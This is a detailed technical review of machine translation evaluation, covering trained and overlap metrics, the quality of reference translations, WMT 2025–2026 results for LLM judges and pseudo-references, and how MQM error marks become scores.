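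where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A small neural network $f$ turns $x$ into a score. Training adjusts the network and the language model to bring the scores closer to the human ratings $y$ of $N$ earlier translations, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2$$

Another version of COMET learns from pairs of translations to place the better one nearer than the worse one to the source and the reference in its vector space.

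Rei and colleagues tested both versions of COMET on pairs of translations from WMT's 2019 evaluation. WMT had kept only pairs whose human ratings differed by more than 25 points out of 100. For English–German, BLEU, the oldest metric, picked the better translation in 62% of pairs, chrF in 66%, BERTScore in 68% and the pair-trained COMET, the newest, in 71%. Even COMET disagreed with the raters on more than a quarter of these seemingly clear cases, though some of those disagreements may be the raters' mistakes.

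MetricX, Google's trained metric, also learns by minimising the squared difference from human scores. Unlike COMET, it puts the texts into a language model together, so the model can compare them word by word before it produces a score. In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) trained it first on direct assessments, which cover nearly 50 language pairs, and then mostly on MQM scores, which are more reliable but cover only a few. It predicts an MQM error score from 0 to 25, where 0 is best. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version whose score has no upper limit, because long passages can contain more than 25 points' worth of errors. This version's input also names the two languages and specifies whether to predict an MQM or an ESA score.

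Trained metrics may miss errors that are rare in their training data. The MetricX-24 team tested for this by damaging translations and measuring how often a metric scored the original above the damaged copy. The previous year's MetricX scored the original higher in 58% of cases when a large part of the text was missing, and in 38% when the translation appeared twice in a row. The 2024 reference-based version reached 99% on both tests. The team had not trained it on artificial duplicates, but they had trained it on artificial omissions made in the same way as the test examples, so real omissions are probably harder to detect.

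None of their tests covers negation. The closest test, for missing text, removed a whole sentence or at least a fifth of the words, whereas candidate A lacks one short word. Training on human ratings can in principle make a metric sensitive to this word, but plain BERTScore has no such training. Whether it does depends on how often past raters came across a missing "not" and noticed it. More generally, Lavie and colleagues report that in 2025 metrics could still overrate fluent text that had little to do with the source, as specially designed test sets showed.

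### Is a good translation close to the reference?

Reference-based metrics rely on the reference being correct and representative of good translations. If it is both, an output close to the reference is probably good, and one far from it is probably bad. Candidate A shows that closeness indicates quality only if the metric also detects small changes that greatly affect meaning. Whenever a good translation looks unlike the reference, its distance from the reference wrongly suggests that it is bad.

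References are usually correct, but translators make mistakes and take liberties. In *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, Zouhar and Bojar (2024) scored one Czech machine translation against each of 17 references. The English source sentence was about Disney and Sony collaborating on a Spider-Man film. Some of the translators had left out the verb "collaborate", and the 2020 version of COMET penalised the machine translation for keeping it. The machine translation's score, multiplied by 100, was 121 with the most favourable reference and −42 with the least favourable.

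Even a correct reference may be unrepresentative. Zouhar and Bojar had 13 references they considered good for the headline "Three Scottish students named among Europe's best". Depending on the reference, the BLEU score of one machine translation ranged from 10 to 100, and its COMET score from 78 to 131. The best human translation gave the lowest BLEU when used as the reference, because it restructured the sentence. If such differences were random, they would matter little for ranking systems.

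Human translators tend to follow the word order and phrasing of the source. Linguists call the result *translationese*. A metric that uses references in this style consistently gives an advantage to systems that translate literally.

### Rewriting the references

Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, measured this effect by changing the references but not the metrics. They used the 22 English–German systems from WMT's 2019 evaluation and commissioned a second professional translation of all 1,997 sentences. Other linguists then rewrote both sets of references, with instructions to change the wording as much as possible while keeping the meaning. In an earlier trial with milder instructions, the linguists had made only small changes, which barely affected the scores.

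Paraphrasing WMT's reference raised BLEU's Kendall's tau with the human ranking of the systems from 0.72 to 0.79, which corresponds to about eight more of the 231 system pairs in the right order. The gain was larger on the 2018 data, from 0.75 to 0.91. Tau also rose for two metrics that use embeddings, from 0.78 to 0.82 for BERTScore and from 0.78 to 0.84 for YiSi-1. However, TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, did no better with the paraphrased version of WMT's reference.

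The improvement was most visible among the best systems. People rated Facebook's system highest, but its BLEU ranked sixth among the top seven with the standard reference and first with the paraphrased one. Its BLEU fell from 43.6 to 15.1 even as its rank rose, so a low score alone is weak evidence about quality. The four-word sequences that this system most often shared with the standard reference were stock phrases such as the German for "he said", while those it most often shared with the paraphrases were mostly names and facts, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia".

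Freitag and colleagues also compared three systems of their own. The first learned only from existing translations. The second added a model that rewrites output to make it sound more natural. The third used *back-translation*, in which software translates ordinary German texts into English to create extra training pairs with natural German as the output.

| Measure | Existing translations only | With automatic rewriting | With back-translation |
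|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating of adequacy (0–100) | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, standard reference | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, paraphrased reference | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

With the standard reference, the system that people liked least gets the highest BLEU score. With the paraphrased reference, BLEU ranks the systems in the same order as people did, but the margins are only 0.2 points, and three systems are too few to show that it always would. The reversal under the standard reference is much larger, so it is less likely to be due to chance. A developer relying on BLEU might have abandoned both improvements, and Freitag and colleagues suspect that this has happened in past research.

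Raters gave the paraphrases lower adequacy scores than the translations they came from. WMT's reference scored 85.3 and its paraphrase 81.8. BLEU thus worked better with the references that raters judged less accurate. The researchers suggest that raters may score literal translations higher because these are easier to check against the source. If so, the human ratings have some of the same bias toward literal translation as BLEU.

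### When the output is better than the reference

No output can score higher under an overlap metric than an exact copy of the reference. Changes that improve on the reference therefore lower the score, just as mistakes do. A trained metric doesn't have this limit, but it still takes the reference as input, which can lower the score of a better output.

The 2020 experiment suggests that systems had already reached this point. On the same 100-point scale, raters gave the back-translation system 87.8 for adequacy, WMT's reference 85.3 and the second professional translation 86.7. The gaps are small, and different raters may have scored the systems and the references, so this is weak evidence that the system was better than the translators. It is stronger evidence that the system and the translators were close in quality. If they were, distance from the reference is a poor guide to which of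 two good systems is better.

Professional references can also be improved. When the researchers kept the higher-rated of the two professional translations for each sentence, the average rating rose to 92.8. Part of this gain is not real, because they used the same ratings to choose the translations and to assess the result, which favours translations that were rated too high by chance.

### Better references, and more of them

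Zouhar and Bojar compared four sets of English–Czech references: two from ordinary translation agencies, one from a high-quality agency and one from academics who specialise in translation. They measured how well six metrics, including BLEU, chrF and COMET, agreed with human ratings of individual outputs. The average tau was 0.129 with the worst references, 0.154 with those from the high-quality agency and 0.147 with the academics' translations, which were the best and the most expensive. The academics had restructured sentences to make the Czech natural, whereas the machine translations of the time were more literal. Zouhar and Bojar expect such references to work better for the more fluent output of large language models.

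The worst set was also flawed because many of its translations were corrected versions of one competing system's output. Their wording resembles that system's, which can raise its score relative to the others.

Averaging scores over all four references raised the average tau to 0.166, and using more than about seven references added little. BLEU improved most in relative terms, from 0.109 with the best single reference to 0.134, while the 2022 version of COMET rose only from 0.195 to 0.199. All of these values are low. A tau of 0.166 means a metric ranks roughly 58% of pairs correctly, compared with 56% with the worst single reference. The study covers only one language pair and a small set of texts.

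Extra references did not help in the 2020 experiment, where BLEU had a tau of 0.75 with all four references and 0.79 with one paraphrased reference alone. The two results are compatible because the studies used the references differently. Zouhar and Bojar scored individual outputs against each reference and averaged the scores, so every reference had equal influence. Freitag and colleagues ranked whole systems with standard multi-reference BLEU, which counts an n-gram if it occurs in any reference. Most n-grams that matched a paraphrase also matched a standard reference, so adding the paraphrases hardly changed the scores.

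More references can also help outside translation. *BLEUBERI* (2025) describes a test of BLEU on general instructions to chatbots, with references written by language models. BLEU agreed with human preferences about as well as strong *reward models*, which are models trained to predict which answer people prefer. Agreement improved with more references, especially when more capable models had written them. This is surprising because BLEU is a crude metric and an open-ended instruction can have many good answers. Several references cover more of those answers than one does, and a reference by a capable model may also contain facts that a good answer needs.

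### What a reference adds

These objections show that references can mislead a metric, but removing the reference would not necessarily improve it. A reference contains decisions made by a skilled person, such as what an ambiguous word means in context or which technical term is standard. A program or a rater who lacks that knowledge can take it from the reference. The reference also lets the metric compare two texts in the same language. Rei and colleagues point out that language models' representations of different languages are poorly aligned, and they expected COMET to get its most important information from the reference. If a metric misinterprets the source sentence about the committee, it may still detect the error in candidate A from the word "not" in the reference.

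How much a reference helps a metric depends on the reference's quality. In Zouhar and Bojar's data, the 2020 version of COMET had a tau of 0.185 when it used references from the high-quality agency and 0.172 with the worst ones. The reference-free version had 0.171, so the worst references added almost nothing. The MetricX-24 team trained a single model on examples with and without references so that it could learn when to discount the reference, and reported that it learned to rely less on poor ones.

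In WMT's 2025 evaluation, Lavie and colleagues tested two versions of TASER, an LLM judge that uses OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The version with references had a segment accuracy of 54.9%, compared with 49.9% for the version without. But it was also ahead by 52.8% to 49.3% on the two language pairs that had no references, so the versions must have differed in some other way. The five-point gap therefore probably overstates the value of the references.

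For a cleaner comparison, Juraska and colleagues, who developed MetricX-25, ran one model on WMT's 2024 data with and without references. References raised segment accuracy from 54.8% to 55.5% for English–German, from 56.7% to 57.7% for Japanese–Chinese, and from 54.1% to 54.9% on average for nine language pairs with ESA ratings. For English–Spanish, accuracy fell slightly, from 69.3% to 69.1%. In these results, typical WMT references added at most one percentage point to the accuracy of a strong trained metric.

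## Reference-based metrics on translations by language models

*Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, the findings of WMT's 2024 evaluation, concluded that metrics trained on human ratings could cope with language models writing many of the translations. These metrics were still among the strongest across the three language pairs tested. A year later, chrF, which only counts shared character sequences, overtook the trained metric COMET-22 in agreement with human ratings, both when comparing systems and when comparing individual translations.

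### The 2025 results

Lavie and colleagues tested 48 automatic scorers in 2025, including 12 general-purpose language models that they prompted to act as judges. The translations and human ratings came from the translation task that Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Its organisers made the test harder than in earlier years. They used a program to pick source passages likely to be difficult, and included short stories and transcripts of speech. About 20 systems translated each passage. Annotators rated only the half of the passages whose translations differed most from one another according to chrF.

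Professional translators wrote references for 14 of the 16 language pairs. Annotators rated translations in 12 of these pairs with ESA and in the other two, Japanese–Chinese and English–Korean, with MQM. The table shows average agreement over the 14 pairs, measured by SPA for systems and by accuracy with tie calibration for segments.

| Metric | How it works | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
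| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER | LLM judge, with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge, no reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Embeddings | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Shared characters | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Embeddings | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | Shared words | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | Trained, with reference | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | Trained, with reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
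| Sentinel | Trained, translation only | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | Trained, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel | Trained, source only | 0.509 | 0.193 |

The best judges were clearly ahead at ranking systems, followed by metrics that simply compare the output with the reference. YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore were the top three on segments, but their lead was small. For example, chrF scored 0.554 and COMET-22 scored 0.539, a difference of about 15 correct pairs in every thousand. The difference of 0.08 between these two metrics at ranking systems matters more to a developer. COMETKiwi-22, which developers often use when they have no reference, ranked systems hardly better than the sentinel that uses only the source and therefore has no information about the systems.

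The judges' low segment-level accuracies are probably due in part to the statistic. The source-only sentinel gives every translation of a passage the same score, so it is right only when people also rated two translations equally. Its accuracy of 0.193 therefore implies that about 19% of pairs were ties. Random scores with many decimal places would almost never tie, so they would be right on about half of the remaining 81%, for an accuracy of about 0.40. Claude 4 scored 0.352, and 11 of the 12 models that the organisers prompted were below 0.40. Since Claude 4 ranks systems so well, it is unlikely to be worse than chance at comparing translations. These models probably gave the same round number, such as 85, to many translations that people had rated differently. Tie calibration can't correct this, because it can turn small differences into ties but can't separate equal scores.

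### What the organisers could not explain

Lavie and colleagues called the success of the simple metrics surprising and did not find its cause. They suggested several changes from earlier years that might have contributed: harder and longer passages, fewer segments per language pair, and a wider range of languages and translation quality.

These changes would plausibly hurt trained metrics most. COMET-22 learned from ratings that WMT collected between 2017 and 2019, before large language models were producing translations, and most of those ratings were of single sentences. chrF has no training data that could go out of date. BERTScore, YiSi-1 and COMET-22 all use the same multilingual language model, XLM-RoBERTa, for most of these languages. Only COMET-22 was trained on human ratings, and it did worst of the three in the table. The problem is therefore probably what COMET-22 learned from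 old ratings, or how it compresses a long passage into a single vector, rather than the underlying model.

The choice of passages may also have helped the simple metrics. Annotators rated the passages where the systems' translations differed most in the characters they used, which gave chrF the most differences to measure. The organisers chose these passages to avoid paying people to rate near-identical translations, and they did not test whether the choice favoured any metric.

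They tested whether SPA was responsible. To run its significance tests, SPA averages segment scores, which isn't how BLEU and chrF normally score a whole test set. But with ordinary pairwise accuracy, chrF reached 0.783 and COMET-22 0.701, almost the same as before.

### Systems tuned on the metrics

Developers use metrics to improve their systems as well as to report results. In *re-ranking*, a system generates several translations of a passage and keeps the one with the best reference-free score. In *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, software scores each candidate against the others, as if they were references, and keeps the one with the highest average. A developer can also use a metric as the reward in training, so that the model learns to write text that scores well. These methods improve translations where the metric is accurate, but they also favour any text that it scores too highly.

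*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which the translation task's organisers published before the human ratings were ready, cautions that an automatic ranking may favour systems that use re-ranking or minimum Bayes risk decoding.

To measure the effect, Lavie and colleagues recalculated SPA without the systems that developers had probably tuned on metrics. The remaining systems were mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

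| Metric | SPA, all systems | SPA, without probably tuned systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| MetricX-25 (main entry) | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| Sentinel (translation only) | 0.572 | 0.684 |

chrF's lead over COMET-22 shrank from 0.080 to 0.016. Tuned systems therefore seem to account for about four fifths of COMET-22's deficit on systems. Removing systems also changes the test in other ways, and the remaining ones might simply have been easier to rank. In that case, though, chrF and GPT-4.1 should have improved as well, and they didn't.

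The sentinel gained most, although it takes neither the source nor the reference as input. This suggests that the tuned systems had learned a style that trained metrics score highly regardless of the source text. The organisers had also used automatic metrics to choose which systems people would rate, so systems that the metrics overrated were more likely to be included.

Lavie and colleagues advise against evaluating a system with any metric used in its training. This is hard to do when comparing other people's systems, since developers don't always disclose which metrics they used. BLEU and chrF have an advantage here because hardly anyone optimises for them any more. The organisers did not repeat the analysis for segments, so the simple metrics' small lead there remains unexplained.

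### Fluent text in the wrong language

Language models also sometimes write in the wrong language, dialect or script, an error that was rare in the translations that metrics scored before. In 2025, some systems translated into Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, wrote Serbian in Latin instead of Cyrillic letters, or produced a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal. The metrics that the organisers used to choose systems for human rating had not flagged any major problem with these systems.

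Lavie and colleagues tested whether metrics could find catastrophic translations, which they defined as those with an ESA score below 10. For each metric and language, they chose the cut-off that gave the highest F1. They tested the second set of human ratings the same way.

| F1 for catastrophic translations | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human annotation | 98% | 78% | 86% |
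| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 39% | 74% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 84% | 58% | 55% |
| COMET-22 | 79% | 30% | 42% |
| chrF | 80% | 36% | 17% |
| Sentinel (source only) | 76% | 18% | 8% |

The F1 scores in the Arabic column overstate how well the metrics detect catastrophic translations. If a share $p$ of the translations is catastrophic, a program that flags everything has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$. No metric scored below 76%, and many scored exactly 76%, so that is probably the score for flagging everything, which would mean that about 61% of the Arabic translations were catastrophic. chrF's 80% is therefore only slightly better than flagging everything, whereas the second annotation reached 98%.

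chrF's result for Serbian is odd. A translation in Latin letters has almost no characters in common with a Cyrillic reference, so chrF ought to give it a score near zero. Perhaps annotators rated many Latin-script translations above 10, which would make a low chrF a frequent false alarm, but Lavie and colleagues don't discuss it.

People did not always do better than the metrics. For translations into Russian, the second annotation had an F1 of 13% and GPT-4.1 had 15%. For Icelandic, the figures were 46% and 54%. When annotators disagree this much about which translations are catastrophic, a low F1 is weak evidence that a metric is poor.

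A worse problem appeared when researchers used metrics to select translations. For WMT's 2026 test, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026, *In the Blind*) built *pseudo-references*, machine translations that serve as references. Seven models translated 3,277 documents into 14 languages under up to five prompts, producing up to 26 candidates per document. The researchers then ranked the candidates with two reference-free metrics, MetricX-24 and a version of COMETKiwi, and kept the candidate with the best average rank.

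A language-identification program flagged 154 of the winners as being in the wrong language. Nine were false alarms in which it mistook Indonesian for Malay. Most of the rest were fluent text in a language with more training data than the target language. Of the 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, and of the 198 that should have been in Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian. Every candidate pool came from several models, so it often contained a correct translation that did not win.

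When Kanojia and colleagues scored each of the top three candidates against the other two, as in minimum Bayes risk decoding, 87 of the winning candidates were still in the wrong language. If two of the three candidates are in Russian, each raises the other's score.

Their solution was to subtract a penalty. They expressed each candidate's MetricX score as $z$, the number of standard deviations by which it was better than the average candidate for that document. If the language-identification program assigned the text to the wrong language with confidence $p$, the final score was

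$$F = z - 3p$$

For example, a Russian candidate with $z = 1.2$ and $p = 0.95$ ends up at −1.65 and loses to a Kazakh one at 0.8. The penalty reduced the number of winning documents in the wrong language from 162 to zero. The predicted quality of those 162 documents was only slightly higher than that of the correct translations that replaced them. The metric therefore scored the two languages almost equally, which is enough to cause many errors when it picks one winner from a large pool.

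Comparing the output with a correct Kazakh reference would usually show that a translation was in Russian, because few words would match. But if the 154 documents had been used as references in the test, chrF would have given higher scores to systems that made the same mistake.

### Good references and poor ones

In 2025, the quality of the professional references varied by language pair. The organisers had people rate the references alongside the systems' output. In five language pairs, including English–Estonian and English–Icelandic, the reference was better than every system. In three others it was mediocre, ranking between 9th and 11th of 19 for English–Russian, 11th and 13th of 19 for English–Chinese, and 9th and 12th of 21 for Czech–German.

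Lavie and colleagues compared each metric's average SPA in these two groups. It changed as follows from the pairs with good references to those with poor ones.

| Metric | Uses the reference | Change in SPA |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | Yes | −0.163 |
| chrF | Yes | −0.152 |
| BLEU | Yes | −0.151 |
| BERTScore | Yes | −0.148 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | −0.043 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.030 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | No | +0.178 |
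| Llama 3.1 (8B) | No | +0.199 |

The metrics that had done surprisingly well overall were also the most sensitive to poor references, as expected when about half of the systems translate better than the reference. Poor references affected COMET-22 much less, probably because it also uses the source text and was trained on human ratings of translations.

The two groups differ in more than their references, however. GPT-4.1 did not use the references, so its loss of 0.030 must have other causes. If that loss is the baseline, poor references account for a further loss of about 0.12 for chrF and 0.01 for COMET-22. The small language models improved by almost 0.2, so using them as the baseline would give very different estimates. Russian, Chinese and German have a great deal of training data, and small models may handle them better than Estonian or Icelandic. With three language pairs in one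 group and five in the other, it isn't possible to separate the effect of the references from that of the languages.

The direction of the result still fits the older experiments with paraphrased references. It also implies that chrF and BLEU most need an excellent reference in the languages with the most data, where machine translation is best and a professional reference is least likely to be better than the systems' output. In a language such as Icelandic, an ordinary professional may still outperform every system, and chrF works well with that professional's translation as the reference.

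### How large a difference has to be

Even a metric that agrees well with human ratings on average can't settle a close comparison. Lavie and colleagues therefore calculated how far apart two systems' scores have to be before people would probably notice a difference. For each pair of systems, they recorded the difference in metric scores and whether the human ratings differed significantly. They then fitted a curve for the probability of a significant difference in human ratings, which could only rise as the metric difference grew, and found where it reached 80%. They did the same for the significance of differences in the metric's own scores, which they tested by repeatedly drawing random samples of segments.

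| Metric | Difference for 80% confidence that the metric's own scores differ significantly | Difference for 80% confidence that human ratings differ significantly |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5 | 6.1 |

A difference in metric scores would have to be three to four times as large for people to notice it as for it to be statistically significant. A significant difference of one BLEU point means that the same system would probably score higher on similar texts, but the reason could be something readers don't care about, such as more literal phrasing. According to Lavie and colleagues, researchers have often treated half a point of BLEU as meaningful, which is too little even to be statistically significant.

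These cut-offs are averages over 14 language pairs and can't replace a significance test or human evaluation, as the organisers stress. They also depend on how many segments people rated, because smaller differences become significant with more ratings.

The absolute value of a score can be even more misleading than a difference between scores. Kanojia and colleagues took the best-rated translation of each of 1,409 passages from the 2025 data and scored it with MetricX-24, which predicts MQM penalties without a reference. The English–Chinese translations had a nearly perfect average ESA score of 98.9, yet MetricX predicted a penalty of 5.0 points, equivalent to one major error. For English–Estonian, the average ESA score was 88.9 and the predicted penalty was 8.3.

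Selecting the best translation is correspondingly hard. On 25,824 rated translations from 37 systems, MetricX-24 matched human judgements on 58.3% of pairs of translations, a version of COMETKiwi on 56.6%, and xCOMET, a trained metric that also marks errors, on 55.9%. On the 1,409 best translations, MetricX correlated with human ratings at 0.495, far higher than COMETKiwi at 0.071 and xCOMET at 0.166. The sample size suggests that the 0.495 pools all seven language pairs. If so, some of the correlation may only reflect that Estonian and Icelandic translations were worse than Chinese ones.

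### The 2026 results

The published 2026 ranking that compares the main types of metric is in Tencent's *Hy-MT3*, which reproduces rows from the official findings. These rows cover eight language pairs that the organisers asked every participant to prioritise, including Czech–German, English–Icelandic and English–Northern Sámi. PDP compares differences between translations of the same source, and SPA again measures agreement with human judgements of systems.

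| Metric | Type | Segments (PDP) | Systems (SPA) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | LLM judge, no reference | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | LLM judge, no reference | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| chrF | Shared characters | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | Trained, with reference | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| spBLEU | Shared word pieces | 0.566 | 0.885 | 0.725 |
| GEMBA-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | LLM judge, no reference | 0.510 | 0.884 | 0.697 |
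| xCOMET-XXL | Trained | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |
| BERTScore | Embeddings | 0.496 | 0.858 | 0.677 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | Trained, no reference | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.575 |

The best evaluators based on language models clearly outperform conventional metrics, but not all of them do, as Tencent concludes. GEMBA-poly's average is lower than those of chrF, COMET-22 and spBLEU. Tencent's own judge averages 0.832, slightly higher than any of these, but Tencent ran it after the official results were available, and a lead of 0.002 over a judge that uses the same Gemini model means little.

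The underlying model made a large difference in 2025 too. With the same prompt, GPT-4.1 had an SPA of 0.849 and Mistral 7B had one of 0.527. Model size isn't the only factor, though. The official findings are subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, but the rows Tencent selected don't show which models this refers to.

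Judges overtook chrF on segments between 2025 and 2026, but the two evaluations differ in nearly every respect that could affect the result, so improvements in language models may not be the reason.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Language pairs compared | 14 | 8 |
| Human ratings | ESA for 12 pairs, MQM for 2 | Contrastive ESA, three outputs side by side |
| References | Professional translations from scratch | Mostly corrected machine translations or pseudo-references |
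| Segment statistic | Accuracy with tie calibration | PDP |
| Strongest general-purpose judges | GPT-4.1, Claude 4 | Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol |

The change in segment statistic probably helped the judges. A judge that gives 85 to two translations rated 84 and 86 gets that pair wrong under the 2025 measure, but loses very little under PDP, which gives small differences little weight. The newer models may also be better at comparing translations. Only a test of the old and new judges with the same data and statistic could show how much each factor contributed.

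COMET-22 and chrF did not change between 2025 and 2026, so their scores give a rough check on how far the test affected system-level results. COMET-22's SPA rose from 0.709 to 0.862, and chrF's rose from 0.789 to 0.890. These rises must come from the test, for instance from a different mix of languages and systems, or from more consistent human ratings. Better models therefore explain at most part of the rise from 0.849 for the best judge of 2025 to 0.924 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The best judge's lead over chrF fell from 0.060 to 0.034. chrF also ranked systems better than COMET-22 again, repeating the surprising result of 2025. The judges' clear advantage in 2026 is on individual translations.

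Nobody knows how the new rating procedure affected the results. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, point out that participants had no substantial set of contrastive ESA ratings to develop their metrics on and could not know how those ratings would differ from ordinary ESA ratings.

Using a judge also costs more than using chrF, which counts characters and needs a reference but no language model. Garland and Berger designed their judge to be as cheap as possible, using GPT-5.4 without reasoning and having it return a score without listing errors. It still had to process 68 million tokens, or word pieces, of input and generate nearly 11 million to score the 2026 test set.

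### References written by machines

If a machine can write the reference, chrF can be used without a human translation in any language that the machine translates well. Kanojia and colleagues ranked 30 systems by chrF on 1,363 segments of the 2026 test that had both a machine-written pseudo-reference and a translation by a person working from scratch. Kendall's tau with the human ranking was 0.83 with the pseudo-references and 0.82 with the human references. Both put about 91% of system pairs in the same order as the human ranking. Across all 16 language pairs and 38 systems, tau was 0.63 with the pseudo-references, but that ranking is less reliable because the set of rated segments differed between systems.

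The equal result on shared segments suggests that machine-written references did not cause chrF's weak performance in 2026, at least for languages with human references. The test doesn't cover the ten language pairs without any human reference, which include Kazakh, Armenian and Belarusian. The researchers say that for some documents in those languages, none of the 26 candidates was trustworthy.

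WMT's annotators also rated the pseudo-references themselves, as if they were another system's output. Pseudo-references taken from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within two ESA points of the strongest systems. Those taken from open models specialised in translation scored 14 to 17 points below the strongest systems, and 24 points below them on transcripts of speech. MetricX had selected the pseudo-references, so it had overrated the specialised models' output. Kanojia and colleagues had warned that developers may have tuned the candidate models on the same kinds of metric that later chose between them. Such tuning would explain the gap, but they did not test this.

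A machine-written reference also raises the score of the system that wrote it. GPT-5.5 produced 23% of the pseudo-references and had the highest chrF of any system, at 64.0, but it came eighth in the human ranking. Tau over 30 systems can still be 0.83 with one such error, but chrF would have misled a developer choosing between GPT-5.5 and a better system. Kanojia and colleagues published the origin of every reference, so other researchers can leave out those that a competing system wrote.

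## How an error count becomes a score

An error score needs no reference, but evaluators have to decide what counts as one error, how many penalty points to give it, whether to divide the total by the length of the text, and how to average the results. Two evaluators who notice the same mistakes can therefore report very different scores.

### From marks to penalty points

If a translated manual uses the wrong name for a button 20 times, annotators following the guidelines of Freitag and colleagues mark all 20 errors. If the errors are minor, the penalty is 20 points. *MQM Terminology*, a glossary from the web standards organisation W3C, describes an option to count repeats of the same error at a reduced rate, which could bring the total close to one point. Freitag and colleagues also ask annotators to mark only the most severe error when one stretch of text contains several. Their formula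 doesn't account for the length of the marked span, so a mistranslated clause receives the same penalty as a mistranslated word of the same severity.

The evaluator then converts each mark into points. WMT used these penalties in 2025:

| Mark | Penalty points |
|---|---|
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Major error | 5 |
| Untranslated segment | 25 (fixed) |

On WMT's negative scale, an untranslated segment scores −25. Minor punctuation errors, such as the wrong style of quotation mark, lower the score only slightly because they leave the meaning intact and software can easily correct them. Omitting the comma in "Let's eat, grandma" changes the meaning, so it is a major error and subtracts the full 5 points.

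Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 for major errors by trying weights from 1 to 10 and checking how much the ranking of systems changed when they resampled the data. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) used a similar test to compare three sets of weights, and found that 1, 5 and 10 for minor, major and critical errors gave the most stable ranking. A stable ranking can still be wrong, so neither test shows that readers find one major error as bad as five minor ones.

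Schemes differ most in how they treat *critical* errors, which can make a whole text unusable or dangerous. Freitag and colleagues left out this severity level because whether an error is critical depends on what the text is for, and WMT counts critical errors as major. According to Freitag and colleagues, the original MQM guidelines recommended 100 points for a critical error and 1 for a minor one. The ratio is 10 to 1 in *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026) and 4 to 1 in *TermJudge* (2026), a terminology metric that uses a narrower scale so that a few critical errors don't dominate a document's score.

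A segment's score also depends on whether the number of marked errors is capped. Freitag and colleagues allowed at most five per segment, so no segment could lose more than 25 points, the penalty for a non-translation. WMT's 2025 rules have no such limit, and a segment with six major errors scores −30. A system that leaves a difficult passage untranslated can therefore score better than one that translates it badly. This is more likely now that segments are whole passages, which are long enough to contain six major errors.

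### Dividing by length

WMT does not divide a segment's penalty by its length. One major error costs 5 points whether the segment has 20 words or 200, so the result is an error score and not an error density. Translation companies, which compare texts of many lengths, usually do divide. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, give the standard formula, which is equivalent to

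$$\text{error density} = 1000 \times \frac{\text{penalty points}}{\text{number of words}}$$

The table applies it to four short texts.

| Length | Errors | Error score | Density per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | One major | 5 | 250 |
| 200 words | One major | 5 | 25 |
| 250 words | One major | 5 | 20 |
| 250 words | Five minor | 5 | 20 |

The two 250-word texts could be leaflets for patients. In one, the translation of "Do not take with alcohol" tells patients to take the medicine with alcohol. The other has five slightly awkward phrases. Both have a density of 20. Lommel and colleagues' default weights give a critical error 25 points, which would raise the first leaflet's density to 100, but only if the annotator marked the error as critical.

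The word count can come from the source or the translation. Lommel and colleagues describe source words as the usual choice, while *Text-Only vs. Image-Aware VLM Judges for Manga Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports points per 100 words of the translation. Dividing by the translation's length gives a wordier translation a better score for the same penalty. If two translations of the same text each have 10 penalty points, but one has 1,000 words and the other 1,200, their densities are 10 and 8.3 points per 1,000 words.

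Companies often subtract the penalty from 100 so that a higher score is better. If one penalty point per word gives a score of zero, both leaflets score 98. *LQM* (2026) uses this formula with a minimum score of zero and 25 points for a critical error. A single critical error therefore reduces the score of any sentence of up to 25 words to zero, and further errors can't lower it.

The way scores are averaged can change the result as much as dividing by length does. Suppose a 20-word segment has one major error, worth 5 penalty points, and a 200-word segment has none. WMT gives every segment equal weight, so the average error score is 2.5. Dividing the total penalty by the total number of words gives a density of 22.7 per 1,000 words, but averaging the two segments' densities gives 125, because the short segment then counts as much as the long one. The manga study avoids this problem by pooling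 all 180 of its pages before dividing.

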